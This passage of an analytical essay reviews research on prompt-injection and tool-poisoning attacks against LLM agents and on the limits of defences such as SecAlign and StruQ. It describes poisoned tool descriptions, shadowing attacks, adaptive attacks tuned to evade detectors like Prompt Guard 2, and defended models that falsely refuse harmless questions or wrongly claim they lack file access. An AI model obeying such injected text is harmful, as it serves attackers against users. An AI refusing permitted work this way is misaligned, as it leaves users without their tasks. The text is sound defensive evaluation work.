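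The model trained on swapped examples relied on how close an instruction was to the start of the text. On a simple password task, it was right every time until the researchers put general text, such as a sentence about being an AI assistant, before the main instruction, and its accuracy fell below 50%. To check that the content of the added text wasn't responsible, they inserted empty filler instead, or changed only the numbers that encode each token's position. The model again became less likely to follow the system's instruction as its distance from the start grew.

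The researchers reduced this second shortcut by adding training examples with general text at the start. They also tried a more general fix, which leaves a gap in the position numbers between the system message and the user's message so that the model can tell them apart more easily. Without swapped examples (last column of the table), the gap helped on some attacks, but on the TensorTrust sets it helped much less than the swapped examples did. With swapped examples, the gap made both Llama and Gemma models more robust to added text.

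Wang and colleagues argue that developers who fix shortcuts one at a time will keep finding new ones, and that stronger signals of role are a better solution. That seems plausible, but their table shows that a stronger signal doesn't replace good training data. Defending against tool poisoning would also require a finer signal, because a poisoned description in the system message would be on the trusted side of the gap. Each tool's provider would need a separate signal.

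### The same order from a user and from a tool

Syed and Yasaei varied the source of the malicious order in attacks much closer to tool poisoning. Of the 98 cases they wrote, 50 put the order in a tool's description, 24 put it in a tool's output, and 24 are shadowing attacks. For each case, they also wrote a version that put the same order and made-up justification in the user's message. Both versions had the same available tools and scoring rule.

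The next table shows how often, in percent, each model carried out the order. The source effect is the user's rate minus the tool's.

| Model | Order in tool text | Order in user's message | Source effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 47.3 | 36.7 | −10.5 |
| GLM 4.6 | 37.1 | 35.4 | −1.7 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 43.9 | 45.6 | 1.7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 59.2 | 85.7 | 26.5 |
| GLM 4.5 Air | 34.7 | 61.2 | 26.5 |
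| DeepSeek V3 | 45.6 | 75.9 | 30.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 39.3 | 74.6 | 35.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40.1 | 79.3 | 39.1 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 41.5 | 83.7 | 42.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25.2 | 73.1 | 48.0 |

The paper counts both columns as attack success rates, but a high rate in the second column isn't a failure of source discipline, because a user may ask an agent to open the user's own login keys. Seven of the ten models followed the user at least 26 percentage points more often than the tool, which shows that they take some account of the source. But even Gemma 3, which had the largest gap, followed the tool a quarter of the time.

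GPT-OSS 120B is the only model that followed the tool clearly more often than the user. This may be partly because it declined some of the user's orders when the action looked dangerous, which would lower the source effect without any extra trust in tools. That would still be strange from a security point of view, because an order would face less scrutiny when it came from the less trusted source.

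The developers of five of the models advertise tool use as a main goal of training. These models had an average source effect of 11.6 points, compared with 35.8 for the other five. For orders in tool descriptions alone, the averages were 7.1 and 44.0. Training a model to use tools may therefore teach it to trust their descriptions, which would make sense because they contain many legitimate instructions. However, the source effects in the first group range from −10.5 to 42.2, so it is hard to predict a particular model's source effect from how its developer advertises it.

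Syed and Yasaei also compared descriptions with tool outputs. The models advertised for tool use followed the order 53.3% of the time when it was in a description and 6.7% when it was in an output. For the other models, the rates were 46.0% and 16.7%. This gap is weaker evidence than it looks that models treat descriptions as instructions and outputs as data, because the description figures come from one set of 50 cases and the output figures from a different set of 24, so the goals and the wording differ too. The comparison between the user and the tool is more reliable because it uses the same cases for both.

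Neither comparison shows what resistance training does, because the study didn't test any defences and doesn't identify any of the ten models as having had such training. It also kept the wording fixed within each pair, so it covers only half of the two-by-two test.

A developer could run the same pairs on one model before and after resistance training. Suppose that before training, the model follows the order in 40 of 100 runs when it comes from a tool and in 79 of 100 when it comes from the user. If the counts after training are 5 and 77, the model has learned to distinguish the sources. If they are 5 and 20, it has mostly learned to refuse that kind of order whatever its source. The developer should use harmless orders, because a model may have good reason to refuse a harmful one from anybody.

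### Harmless questions in a suspicious place

Besides wording, a model can use an instruction's position, rather than its authority, to decide whether to follow it. Models trained on an earlier version of SecAlign++ learned to ignore whichever instruction came last.

In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for this in Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. They tested each model before and after two kinds of resistance training, SecAlign and StruQ. StruQ is an older method that puts instructions and data in separate marked fields and trains the model to follow only the instructions. They put two unrelated, harmless exam questions in one prompt and recorded how often the model failed to answer each. The questions came from MMLU and from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

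| Model | Training | MMLU, first question | MMLU, second question | GPQA, first question | GPQA, second question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | None | 0.5 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3 | StruQ | 6.0 | 90.0 | 14.0 | 66.0 |
| Llama-3 | SecAlign | 3.5 | 34.0 | 4.0 | 50.0 |
| Mistral | None | 2.7 | 2.3 | 24.0 | 16.0 |
| Mistral | StruQ | 2.4 | 62.2 | 14.0 | 34.0 |
| Mistral | SecAlign | 1.1 | 89.6 | 6.0 | 74.0 |

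Llama-3 trained with StruQ refused 6% of MMLU questions when they came first and 90% when they came second, and its accuracy fell from 60% to 5%. For Mistral trained with SecAlign, the refusal rate rose from 1.1% to 89.6%. Li and colleagues conclude that the training taught these models to reject later text because of its position.

These are false refusals, so in terms of the two-by-two test they concern only authorised text. They don't show whether an attacker could get through by writing early in the prompt. The models are also small and old, so the exact rates may not apply to current ones.

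The researchers counted a refusal whenever they couldn't extract an answer in the expected format. If a model answered the first question and stopped, they counted it as refusing the second. The defended models wrote much shorter outputs than the originals, so some of these refusals may be answers that ended early.

The prompt format complicates the Llama results further. The appendix shows that the first question was in the user's message but the second was in a separate message labelled "input", the field these defences reserve for data. The model was trained not to act on instructions in that field, so it may ignore the second question because of the field rather than because it comes second.

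The model was still wrong to skip the second question, because the system message asked it to answer both. A model with source discipline would have answered it because the instruction to do so came from a trusted source. But the field and the position changed together, so the Llama results can't show that position caused the model to skip the question.

The Mistral results don't have this problem, because both questions were in a single instruction block. They are the better evidence that the defended models neglect later text. But that format has no separate data field, so it may have been unfamiliar to models trained with one.

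The paper is also inconsistent about its baseline. The main text says the original models were tested with one question and with two, but the appendix says the baseline in the table is the single-question results. If the appendix is right, the table compares defended models on two questions with original models on one. A further experiment largely resolves this concern by giving the original Mistral and the StruQ version the same 173 prompts, each with five MMLU questions. The original kept responding throughout, while the StruQ version's response rate dropped sharply from the second question onwards.

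If nearly every training example contained one task and one answer, the fine-tuning may instead have taught the model to stop after one answer, and the attacks may have had nothing to do with it. A tester could check this by putting a single question after a long harmless passage. If the model answers it, the problem is probably a habit of giving one answer, but if the model ignores it, position is the more likely explanation. Fine-tuning another copy on single tasks without any attacks would also help separate the two.

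### Trigger words and unfamiliar topics

Li and colleagues also tested whether words that are common in attacks cause false alarms. They took 113 harmless prompts, each with three such words, and had the models classify each one as an injection or not. The original Llama-3 wrongly flagged 8 prompts, the StruQ version 14 and the SecAlign version 18. For Mistral, the counts were 3 for the original, 17 for StruQ and none for SecAlign.

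This effect is modest and inconsistent across models, and the models were labelling prompts, not carrying out tasks. The paper's abstract reports an increase of up to 50% from a single trigger word, but the closest figure in the results is for LakeraGuard, an external filter that checks prompts before a model reads them. Its false alarm rate was 9.1% on ordinary prompts and 58.5% on prompts with three trigger words.

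Those two sets contain different prompts, so the trigger words may not explain the whole difference. When the researchers removed them from the second set, LakeraGuard's rate fell only to 47.7%. Something else about the prompts must have caused most of those alarms. ProtectAIv2, another filter, depended on the words much more, and its rate fell from 53.9% to 23.8%.

The researchers' last test is about topics. They argue that defence training covers a narrow range of subjects and makes models worse at others. Across MMLU, GPQA and a small set of competition maths problems, Llama-3's average accuracy fell from 31.6% to 12.8% with StruQ and to 22.4% with SecAlign. Mistral's fell from 23.3% to 12.1% with StruQ and to 10.1% with SecAlign.

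This test may not be independent of the position test. According to the appendix, the models saw one question at a time, but five of the six averages match those from the position test. If both sets of results come from the same runs, unanswered second questions would explain much of the drop in scores. Scores also fell on first questions, where the SecAlign version of Llama-3 scored 55% on MMLU, compared with 68% for the original. But the researchers didn't compare these subjects with ones that were in the training data, so the drop could be a general effect of fine-tuning.

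The Mistral position results are the strongest evidence from the three tests that resistance training can teach a surface pattern. The trigger-word results also suggest this for some models, and the topic results add little evidence.

### What shortcuts do to an agent

A chat user loses one answer to a false refusal, but an agent that refuses a necessary tool call may be unable to finish its task. *The Autonomy Tax* (Li and Zhao, 2026) measured this on 97 tasks from AgentDojo. It looked separately at each agent's first step, when the agent had read only the tool list and the user's request. The agent had not yet received any outside content, so it had no reason to refuse.

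The table shows the results in percent. The last column is the share of tasks in which the agent used all ten steps without finishing.

| Model | Training | Valid first call | Refused | Unusable output | Ran out of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 96.9 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 13.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | StruQ | 22.7 | 8.2 | 69.1 | 19.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | SecAlign | 52.6 | 47.4 | 0.0 | 36.1 |
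| Llama-3.1-8B | Meta-SecAlign | 94.8 | 0.0 | 5.2 | 14.4 |
| Mistral-7B | None | 97.9 | 0.0 | 2.1 | 49.5 |
| Mistral-7B | StruQ | 23.7 | 5.2 | 71.1 | 85.6 |
| Mistral-7B | SecAlign | 53.6 | 46.4 | 0.0 | 99.0 |

In one example, the user asks for a quarterly report in a documents folder. The original Llama-3 lists the files and finds the report. The SecAlign version responds that it can't access files, although the system message lists its file tools. The surrounding software then prompts it to try again, and it repeats this answer until it runs out of steps.

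The first-step results are good evidence that these versions of StruQ and SecAlign damaged tool use, but they don't show which pattern the models learned. In the one example Li and Zhao give of their SecAlign training data, the preferred response to an injected command begins with a refusal. If much of the data looked like that, the models may have learned that refusing is a good response when files are involved. Meta-SecAlign, which Chen and colleagues trained to carry on with the user's task, almost never failed at the first step. Its starting model is missing from the table, so we don't know exactly how much the training damaged its tool use, but the damage can't have been large.

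The figures for whole tasks are harder to interpret. The researchers added attack-like phrases to about 30% of the tool outputs, so these weren't clean runs. Mistral with SecAlign made a valid first call in more than half the tasks but finished only 1% of them, which would fit a model that treats whatever arrives later as untrusted. The paper defines a completed task as one with a correct result, but in every row the percentages for completed tasks and tasks that ran out of steps add up to 100%. Either no agent finished with a wrong answer, which seems unlikely for models of this size, or the researchers counted every finished task as complete.

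Li and Zhao also report that training made models worse at detecting attacks, but they chose the test attacks by outcome. Of the 289 attacks, 160 were ones that an original model had refused and a defended model had carried out, and the other 129 had succeeded against several defences. The original Llama-3 refused 82.7% of the attacks in this set, compared with 37.4% for StruQ and 26.7% for SecAlign. Choosing attacks this way will make the defended models look worse even if they do better on attacks in general. Li and Zhao acknowledge that the set shows what kinds of failure occur, not how common they are. They also scored detection by refusal, so a model that ignored an injection and finished the user's task would count as having missed the attack.

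One of their experiments comes closer to a test of sources. They gave the 8B Meta-SecAlign model 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts, first as user messages and then in the field for untrusted data. Moving the prompts to the data field raised refusals from 68.0% to 79.6% for the harmful ones and from 0.2% to 3.6% for the harmless ones. The model therefore responded to the source, but only weakly. The experiment may have understated this effect, because when the prompts were in the data field, the user's message asked the model to process the request that followed, which gave the text there some authority.

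In the same version, direct requests for something harmful got through 53.4% of the time, compared with 2.8% for attempts to remove the model's restrictions. Wording could explain much of this difference, but the two groups also ask for different things, which may contribute to it.

### Signals inside the model

Probes that read a model's internal activity can also learn the wrong pattern. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, studied probes used to detect injections in an agent's tool outputs. A simple classifier given only the position in the conversation and the length of the text scored 0.91 to 0.98 AUC on the standard test. Probes trained in the usual way flagged a median of 80% of clean conversations at the same points where attacks had occurred, and 98% of harmless notices formatted like attacks. Adding such cases to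 the training data as negative examples cut these rates to 17% and 11% in familiar applications. These results concern monitors, not the agent's behavior.

They also weaken one piece of evidence from the section on other languages. The probe trained on English conversations that still worked on Chinese translations came from the same pipeline that Kale and Vishwanath used for their standard probes. Translation doesn't change where an injection occurs in a conversation, so the probe may have been tracking the injection's position in both languages.

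Syed and Yasaei found that probes also depend on where the text appears. In Llama 3.3 70B, simple probes accurately separated malicious from harmless instructions within user messages and within tool descriptions. But at the deepest layer they tested, a probe trained on one kind of text did little better than guessing on the other. Other experiments showed that the model's activity at that depth influenced its output, so the model may well represent the difference in a form that a simple probe can't detect.

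### What a passing model has to do

In the two-by-two test, both hypotheses predict that a trained model will follow plain instructions from an authorised source and reject attack-like instructions from an unauthorised one. The other two combinations are more informative. To pass, a model has to resist unauthorised text in unfamiliar wording and follow authorised text that looks like an attack.

The tester should word the unauthorised text as differently as possible from the training attacks. If the training used overt commands, attacks that read like documentation are a good choice. The authorised text should instead use the most recognisable features of the training attacks. The legitimate guidance in *RAISED* is a useful example, since some of it deliberately resembles an injection. The authorised instruction should be harmless, and the model must be able to see who wrote it, because otherwise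 a failure could have other causes.

It's best to score the two requirements together. Each test item can be one sentence placed in two sources, and the model passes only if it follows the sentence from the authorised source and ignores it from the other. A model that refuses everything or obeys everything then scores zero. Separate averages can be misleading, because a model that follows 80 of 100 instructions when they are authorised and ignores 80 of the same 100 when they are not may have passed anywhere from 60 to 80 of the pairs.

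The tester should run the same pairs on the original model too. The two shortcuts Wang and colleagues found and the position results from Mistral are also reasons to vary more than the wording. The tester can list the tools in a different order, put general text before the authorised instruction, and have the user make the request late in a long conversation. If the model passes about as many pairs after these changes, it probably isn't using position to decide which instructions to follow.

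## Judging a claim that a model resists new attacks

*Subverting Tool Arguments* claims that a model trained on GRAFT attacks gains resistance that "transfers strongly to unseen baseline attacks". Seven questions help a reader judge how strong the evidence for such a claim is, and the table answers them for this one.

| Question | Answer for the model trained on GRAFT | What follows |
|---|---|---|
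| What attacks were in training? | GRAFT descriptions in the fine-tuning, and unknown text before that | The other attacks are new only to the fine-tuning |
| Which family did the test hold out? | Nine attacks with the same kind of goal, in the same place | The test covers new wording, not new goals or positions |
| How did the untrained model do? | ASR of 44% to 85% on the held-out attacks | The training had room to help |
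| What is the worst held-out score? | 33.3%, for Enhanced-1 | An attacker who can choose still succeeds in a third of runs |
| What happened to benign utility? | Tool selection fell from 93.3% to 78.0% | Lost tool use explains part of the improvement |
| How many independent tasks were there? | Apparently 45 runs per attack, and possibly fewer separate tools | Small differences mean little |
| Could the attacker adapt to the trained model? | Apparently not | The scores set no upper limit on a real attacker's success |

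The questions about training data, the held-out attack family and the baseline come first because their answers determine whether a result measures transfer. If a developer can't answer them, an attack success rate (ASR) of 1% may still be good for users, but it isn't evidence that resistance carried over to attack styles the model had not seen.

### Prompts, idle agents and unlucky families

The trained and untrained models need the same developer instructions when they are tested against the attacks. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows how much those instructions can matter. The company tested its open-weight model, Beam, and ten other models on MirrorDojo, its own version of AgentDojo. It ran each model with and without a short policy in the developer's prompt to treat tool outputs as data and ignore any instructions in them.

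Adding the policy, which is a few sentences in the prompt, cut the attack success rate against one of the models, Inkling 1T, from 43.4% to 1.1%. If a developer fine-tuned a model, added a policy like this one, and compared the result with the original model running without the policy, they would mistake the policy's effect for an effect of the training.

The same tests show why every ASR should be reported with benign utility. On MirrorDojo, attacks succeeded 1.2% of the time against Nemotron 3 Ultra and 3.1% against Beam, but Nemotron completed only 60.8% of the ordinary tasks, while Beam completed 87.6%. On MirrorDyn, which has longer tasks, Nemotron completed only 21.7%. Reflection AI notes that Nemotron's ASR is low partly because the model sometimes doesn't act at all.

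When a tester measures several attack families and reports the highest ASR, that figure probably reflects both a real weakness in the model and bad luck. If nine families all had a true ASR of 20% and the tester ran each one 45 times, the highest of the nine observed rates would average about 29%. The tester should therefore rerun the worst family on new tasks and report the new ASR.

### What 45 runs can show

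Two of the unseen attacks never succeeded against the model trained on GRAFT, and the researchers say they were completely neutralised. If each attack was run 45 times, the evidence is not strong enough to support that claim.

With zero successes in $n$ independent runs, the upper end of a two-sided 95% confidence interval is the success rate $p$ at which a clean result would happen only 2.5% of the time:

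$$(1-p)^n = 0.025 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.025^{1/n}$$

For $n = 45$, this gives a limit of 7.9%. So the attack might still work about once in 13 attempts, and the tester could have missed it by chance. To lower the limit to 1%, the tester would need about 370 runs without a success.

The researchers also say that GRAFT remains the most effective attack after training, at 37.8%, compared with 33.3% for Enhanced-1. In 45 runs, those rates are 17 successes and 15. The standard error of the difference is

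$$\sqrt{\frac{0.378 \times 0.622}{45} + \frac{0.333 \times 0.667}{45}} \approx 0.10$$

The difference is therefore 4 points, with a 95% interval from about −15 to +24, so GRAFT could be much stronger than Enhanced-1 or somewhat weaker.

Comparing the two attacks request by request wouldn't help here, even if both faced the same 45 user requests, though such comparisons are usually more sensitive. The best possible case for GRAFT is that it succeeded on two requests where Enhanced-1 failed, and the attacks had the same result on the other 43. If the attacks were equally strong, two such requests would still both favour the same attack half the time. With separate requests for each attack, a tester would need roughly 1,800 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size.

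The fall in GRAFT's success rate, from 84.4% to 37.8%, is far too large to be due to chance. A sample of 45 is enough to show that training had an effect, but too small to rank the remaining attacks.

Scores on smaller benchmarks are even coarser. The MSB set in the same paper appears to have 16 items, so each item changes the score by 6.25 percentage points. GRAFT's stealthy success rates of 93.8% against Qwen3.8-27B and 100% against Llama-3.3-70B differ by one item. AttackMove scored zero against Meta-SecAlign-70B, but with 16 items the 95% confidence interval for its success rate extends up to 20.6%.

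### Several requests about one tool

All these limits assume that the runs are independent, meaning that knowing the result of one doesn't help predict the result of another. Tests of tool poisoning often break this assumption by reusing the same tool with several user requests, because writing a new request is easier than building a new tool.

Suppose a tester poisons nine tools and writes five requests for each, which makes 45 runs. The five requests about `read_file` all show the model the same poisoned description. A persuasive description will probably work in most of the five runs, and a clumsy one may fail in all of them. A second request about the same tool therefore adds less information than a request about a tenth poisoned tool would.

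Statisticians measure this with the correlation $\rho$ between runs in the same group. If each group has $m$ runs, the effective number of independent runs is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

| Correlation within a tool | Effective runs | Upper limit after zero successes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 7.9% |
| 0.5 | 15 | 21.8% |
| 1 | 9 | 33.6% |

The tester can't estimate $\rho$ from a result with no successes, because every tool has the same result, but can estimate it from the untrained model's results. There, $\rho$ is close to 1 if the attack worked on all five requests for some tools and on none for others, and close to zero if every tool had two or three successes. Training might change $\rho$, so a cautious tester would also report the limit that treats each tool as a single run.

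If some attacks succeed, the tester can get a fair interval for the ASR by resampling whole tools. The tester draws nine tools at random from the nine, allowing repeats, keeps all five runs of each, and recalculates the ASR. The spread of results over thousands of such draws gives the interval. Resampling individual runs would make the interval too narrow.

Runs can also share user tasks and an attack template, as well as a tool. Two of the models that Reflection AI tested had no successful attacks in 949 episodes on MirrorDojo. Treating each episode as independent gives an upper limit of 0.4% on the attack success rate. But the episodes reuse 97 user tasks, and counting tasks instead of episodes raises the limit to 3.7%. Every episode also uses the same attack template, a message that impersonates the user, so the sample size is one for judging how the models would handle a different template.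 Reflection AI warns that a score of zero does not mean a zero failure rate against other attacks.

Shaikh and Montaruli's highest success rate for any class of attack has a similar weakness. Their parameter-binding attacks succeeded in 108 of 208 runs, or 51.9%, but the whole class seems to consist of one scenario, since running a single scenario through 12 frameworks and 18 models produces at most 216 results. The runs are strong evidence that this scenario is dangerous, but much weaker evidence of how well parameter binding works in general, because another author's version might do far better or worse.

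### Why a fixed test can't limit an adaptive attacker

The attacks in a held-out family are usually static. An adaptive attacker sees how the defended model responds and tries something else.

Let $s(a)$ be the chance that attack text $a$ succeeds. A static test with $n$ texts estimates their average, while the best possible attacker gets the maximum over the set $A$ of everything the attacker could write:

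$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(a_i) \;\le\; \max_{a \in A} s(a)$$

The inequality holds because $A$ includes the tester's own texts. A static test therefore gives only a lower bound on how well an attacker can do. A larger sample narrows the interval around the average but does not limit the maximum.

Suppose one in a hundred wordings in a held-out family works every time, and the rest never work. A test with 45 randomly chosen wordings would find no successes 64% of the time. An attacker with a copy of the model could try wordings in private, find one that works after about a hundred attempts on average, and publish it in a tool that thousands of people install. The attacker could also use a family of attacks the tester hasn't thought of.

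In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to bypass 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. Nasr and colleagues conclude that small static tests can be misleading, and that passing an evaluation is necessary for robustness but does not prove it.

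That conclusion seems right for deciding whether a model is safe to deploy against a determined attacker, which no held-out family of attacks can establish. But a held-out test can also show what the training taught, and static attacks have some advantages for that purpose.

A static test can change one thing at a time. For example, the tester can translate a malicious instruction that the trained model resists into Finnish and keep everything else the same. If the Finnish version succeeds, the resistance depended on the language. An adaptive attacker usually changes the wording, length, justification and format together, so a successful attack shows that the model is still vulnerable but doesn't identify which change was responsible.

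Static attacks also allow a direct comparison before and after training, since both versions of the model are tested on the same text. A strong adaptive attacker might eventually succeed 100% of the time against both, which would hide any improvement. A developer also doesn't need a stronger attacker to confirm a bad result on a static test. If encoded attacks that nobody adapted still succeed 38% of the time, the training has a gap.

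A sensible order is to test the static held-out attack families first, fix any failures, and then use an adaptive attacker. The tester should also run that attacker against the untrained model. If it fails there too, it is too weak to show whether the training helped.

An adaptive attack should also be tested on user requests that weren't used to develop it. AttackMove searches for wording that works on a set of sample requests. In *Subverting Tool Arguments*, its success rate on those requests was between 81.9% and 100%, but much lower on new ones. A provider who poisons a tool description can't know exactly what users will ask, so the rate on new requests is the one that matters. Using the rate on the sample requests would exaggerate the danger, just as testing a defence on its training attacks exaggerates how well it works.

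### Which model the attacker practised on

An attacker that learned its methods against one model may do worse against another, which can distort a comparison of the two models. Reflection AI ran into this problem when it hired the security company Gray Swan to test Beam.

Gray Swan took 85 recorded tasks from coding and personal agents. It replayed each one on Beam up to a point where an outsider could have inserted text, then added an injection written by its automated attacker, Shade. The attack succeeded if Beam carried out the attacker's goal in its next turn. In comparing Beam with other models, Reflection AI warns that replaying one model's history on another can cause unexpected behaviour, and that Gray Swan had trained the injection attacker against Claude models.

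The invented numbers below show how the attacker's training could mislead a reader. Each cell gives the percentage of scenarios where the attacker succeeds.

| Attacker trained against | Success against model A | Success against model B |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 15 |
| Model B | 20 | 45 |

A tester who had only the first attacker would conclude that B is much more robust than A. But when each model faces the attacker trained against it, the two are about equally weak. In the Beam comparison, Claude would be A and Beam would be B, so any distortion most likely favours Beam. It could favour Claude instead if Anthropic had trained Claude on similar attacks. Settling this would require the full grid, which means training a separate attacker, with the same budget, against every model in the comparison.

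The ranking of two detectors reversed in this way on the MCPTox cases in *Subverting Tool Arguments*. AttackMove adjusts its text to get past one of them, Prompt Guard 2. Prompt Guard 2 caught 1.3% of AttackMove's descriptions, while Snyk's scanner caught 42.7%. On the Combined template, which was not fitted to either detector, Prompt Guard 2 caught 100% and Snyk's scanner again caught 42.7%. Someone who tested only with AttackMove would have chosen the worse detector for the template.

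The same reasoning applies to a held-out attack family. If a language model writes the test attacks and keeps the ones that beat the original model, the test measures whether the trained model resists attacks that worked before training. The trained model may have new weaknesses that these attacks don't exploit.

### Developers' own injection results

Gray Swan's attacker could make up to 200 attempts on each scenario, so Reflection AI reports both the share of attempts that succeed and the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. For injections and three other kinds of misuse, individual attempts rarely succeeded against Beam, but in most scenarios a persistent search could still find an attack that worked. A developer who published only the first rate would make the model seem much more resistant.

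Repeated attempts also matter in Anthropic's published results. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attackers in a Gray Swan test succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) gives 0.2% for a single attempt against Opus 5. If attempts were independent, at least one of 15 would succeed about 3% of the time. The reported 2.0% is lower, so the successes seem to be concentrated in a few cases.

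The Space Lab also reports that the test's 1,130 attacks cover only 28 scenarios. If each scenario has equal weight, the 2.0% could come from a single scenario in which 15 attempts succeed about 56% of the time, with no successes in the other 27. The average would then be a poor predictor of the success rate in a 29th scenario.

The Opus 5 results also show why readers should check whether a score measures the model alone or a whole product. The Decoder reports that no attacks succeeded in 129 browser scenarios when Anthropic's Auto Mode was on. Auto Mode scans incoming text for hidden instructions and can block a dangerous action before it runs. Without it, attacks succeeded 3.7% of the time on Opus 5 and 0.93% of the time on the smaller Sonnet 5. The rates without Auto Mode are therefore the ones to use when judging the models themselves. If each scenario is treated as one independent trial,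 zero successes in 129 puts the upper limit on the success rate with Auto Mode on at 2.8%.

The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection evaluation in the card. It also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

These results are useful to someone choosing a model, but by themselves they don't show whether resistance carries over to kinds of attack left out of training, as a held-out test would. Browser attacks hide instructions in web pages, and Reflection AI's internal tests put them in tool outputs. Such a score is evidence about tool poisoning only if some of the attacks were in tool descriptions. To treat it as evidence of transfer, a reader also needs to know which kinds of attack the developer had trained on.

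### Claude Opus 4.8 and Amazon Nova Pro on the same attacks

The largest comparison of finished models on poisoned tool metadata is the cross-framework study that Shaikh and Montaruli ran in July 2026 and published that November. Twenty-six of its 45 scenarios target tool descriptions.

Each cell is the result of running one scenario on one model through one framework. The agent received a harmless request and had access to two servers. One offered five working tools for handling files and making web requests, and the other supplied the poisoned metadata. The researchers planted a secret in the agent's files. They marked a cell as vulnerable if the agent made a tool call that served the attacker, or if their own test server recorded contact from the agent. They checked 1,259 transcripts by hand.

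Claude Opus 4.8 was vulnerable in 8 of 530 cells (1.5%), and Amazon Nova Pro in 245 of 493 (49.7%). The totals are below the 540 possible cells per model because the researchers excluded cells that they skipped or that ended in an error.

The gap between the models is far too large to be chance, but the precision of the 1.5% is harder to judge. If the 530 cells were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 0.7% to 3%. But they come from the same 45 scenarios, repeated in up to 12 frameworks, and Shaikh and Montaruli point out that the cells aren't independent. Eight vulnerable cells could mean that eight scenarios each worked once, or that one scenario worked in eight frameworks. The second would be worse for users, because an attacker could rely on it.

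Shaikh and Montaruli also ran the whole study twice, and 93.5% of the cells had the same verdict both times. This shows that the results are repeatable, but the second run added no new attacks, so it can't make the 45 scenarios more representative.

The researchers counted some cells as resistant even though the model never saw the attack. Pydantic AI rejected tools with duplicate names before any model read them, which produced 250 such cells, or about 14 per model. Excluding them would raise Nova Pro's attack success rate to roughly 51% and barely change Opus 4.8's. In another framework, AG2, a model could write the malicious call without the framework completing it.

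The study didn't measure benign utility, which is whether the agents could finish the same tasks without poisoned metadata. Opus 4.8 explicitly refused 223 times, citing the poisoned description. These refusals are good evidence that it often recognised the attack, but they don't show how often the user still got what they had asked for.

These figures are hard to read as transfer mainly because nobody outside the companies knows what the models trained on. Opus 4.8 may have been trained on these kinds of attack, either in safety training or through public articles. Its 1.5% rate would show transfer to unseen attacks only if the resistance came from something else, such as training on injections in web pages and emails. Shaikh and Montaruli took their scenarios from published techniques, and they acknowledge that a low rate may partly reflect exposure to similar attacks during training.

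Comparing older and newer models doesn't show whether a model will resist new attacks. The three newest Claude models in the study were all vulnerable in less than 2% of cells, while two from the previous generation, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, were vulnerable in 12.5% and 14.5%. The improvement could come from better training or from more exposure to published attacks. But Mistral's rate rose from 21.6% for Mistral Large 2 to 43.7% for Mistral Large 3, so being newer, with more opportunity for exposure to these attacks, evidently isn't enough to make a model resistant. Shaikh and Montaruli think the most likely explanation is how much each company invests in alignment. That fits the results, but it doesn't show whether the investment produced general resistance or only resistance to familiar attacks.

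Someone choosing between these two models for an agent that reads tool descriptions written by strangers has a good reason to prefer Opus 4.8. To predict how it would handle a 46th scenario from an attack family it was not trained on, they would need Anthropic to disclose which families its training included, or to train a version with one family left out.
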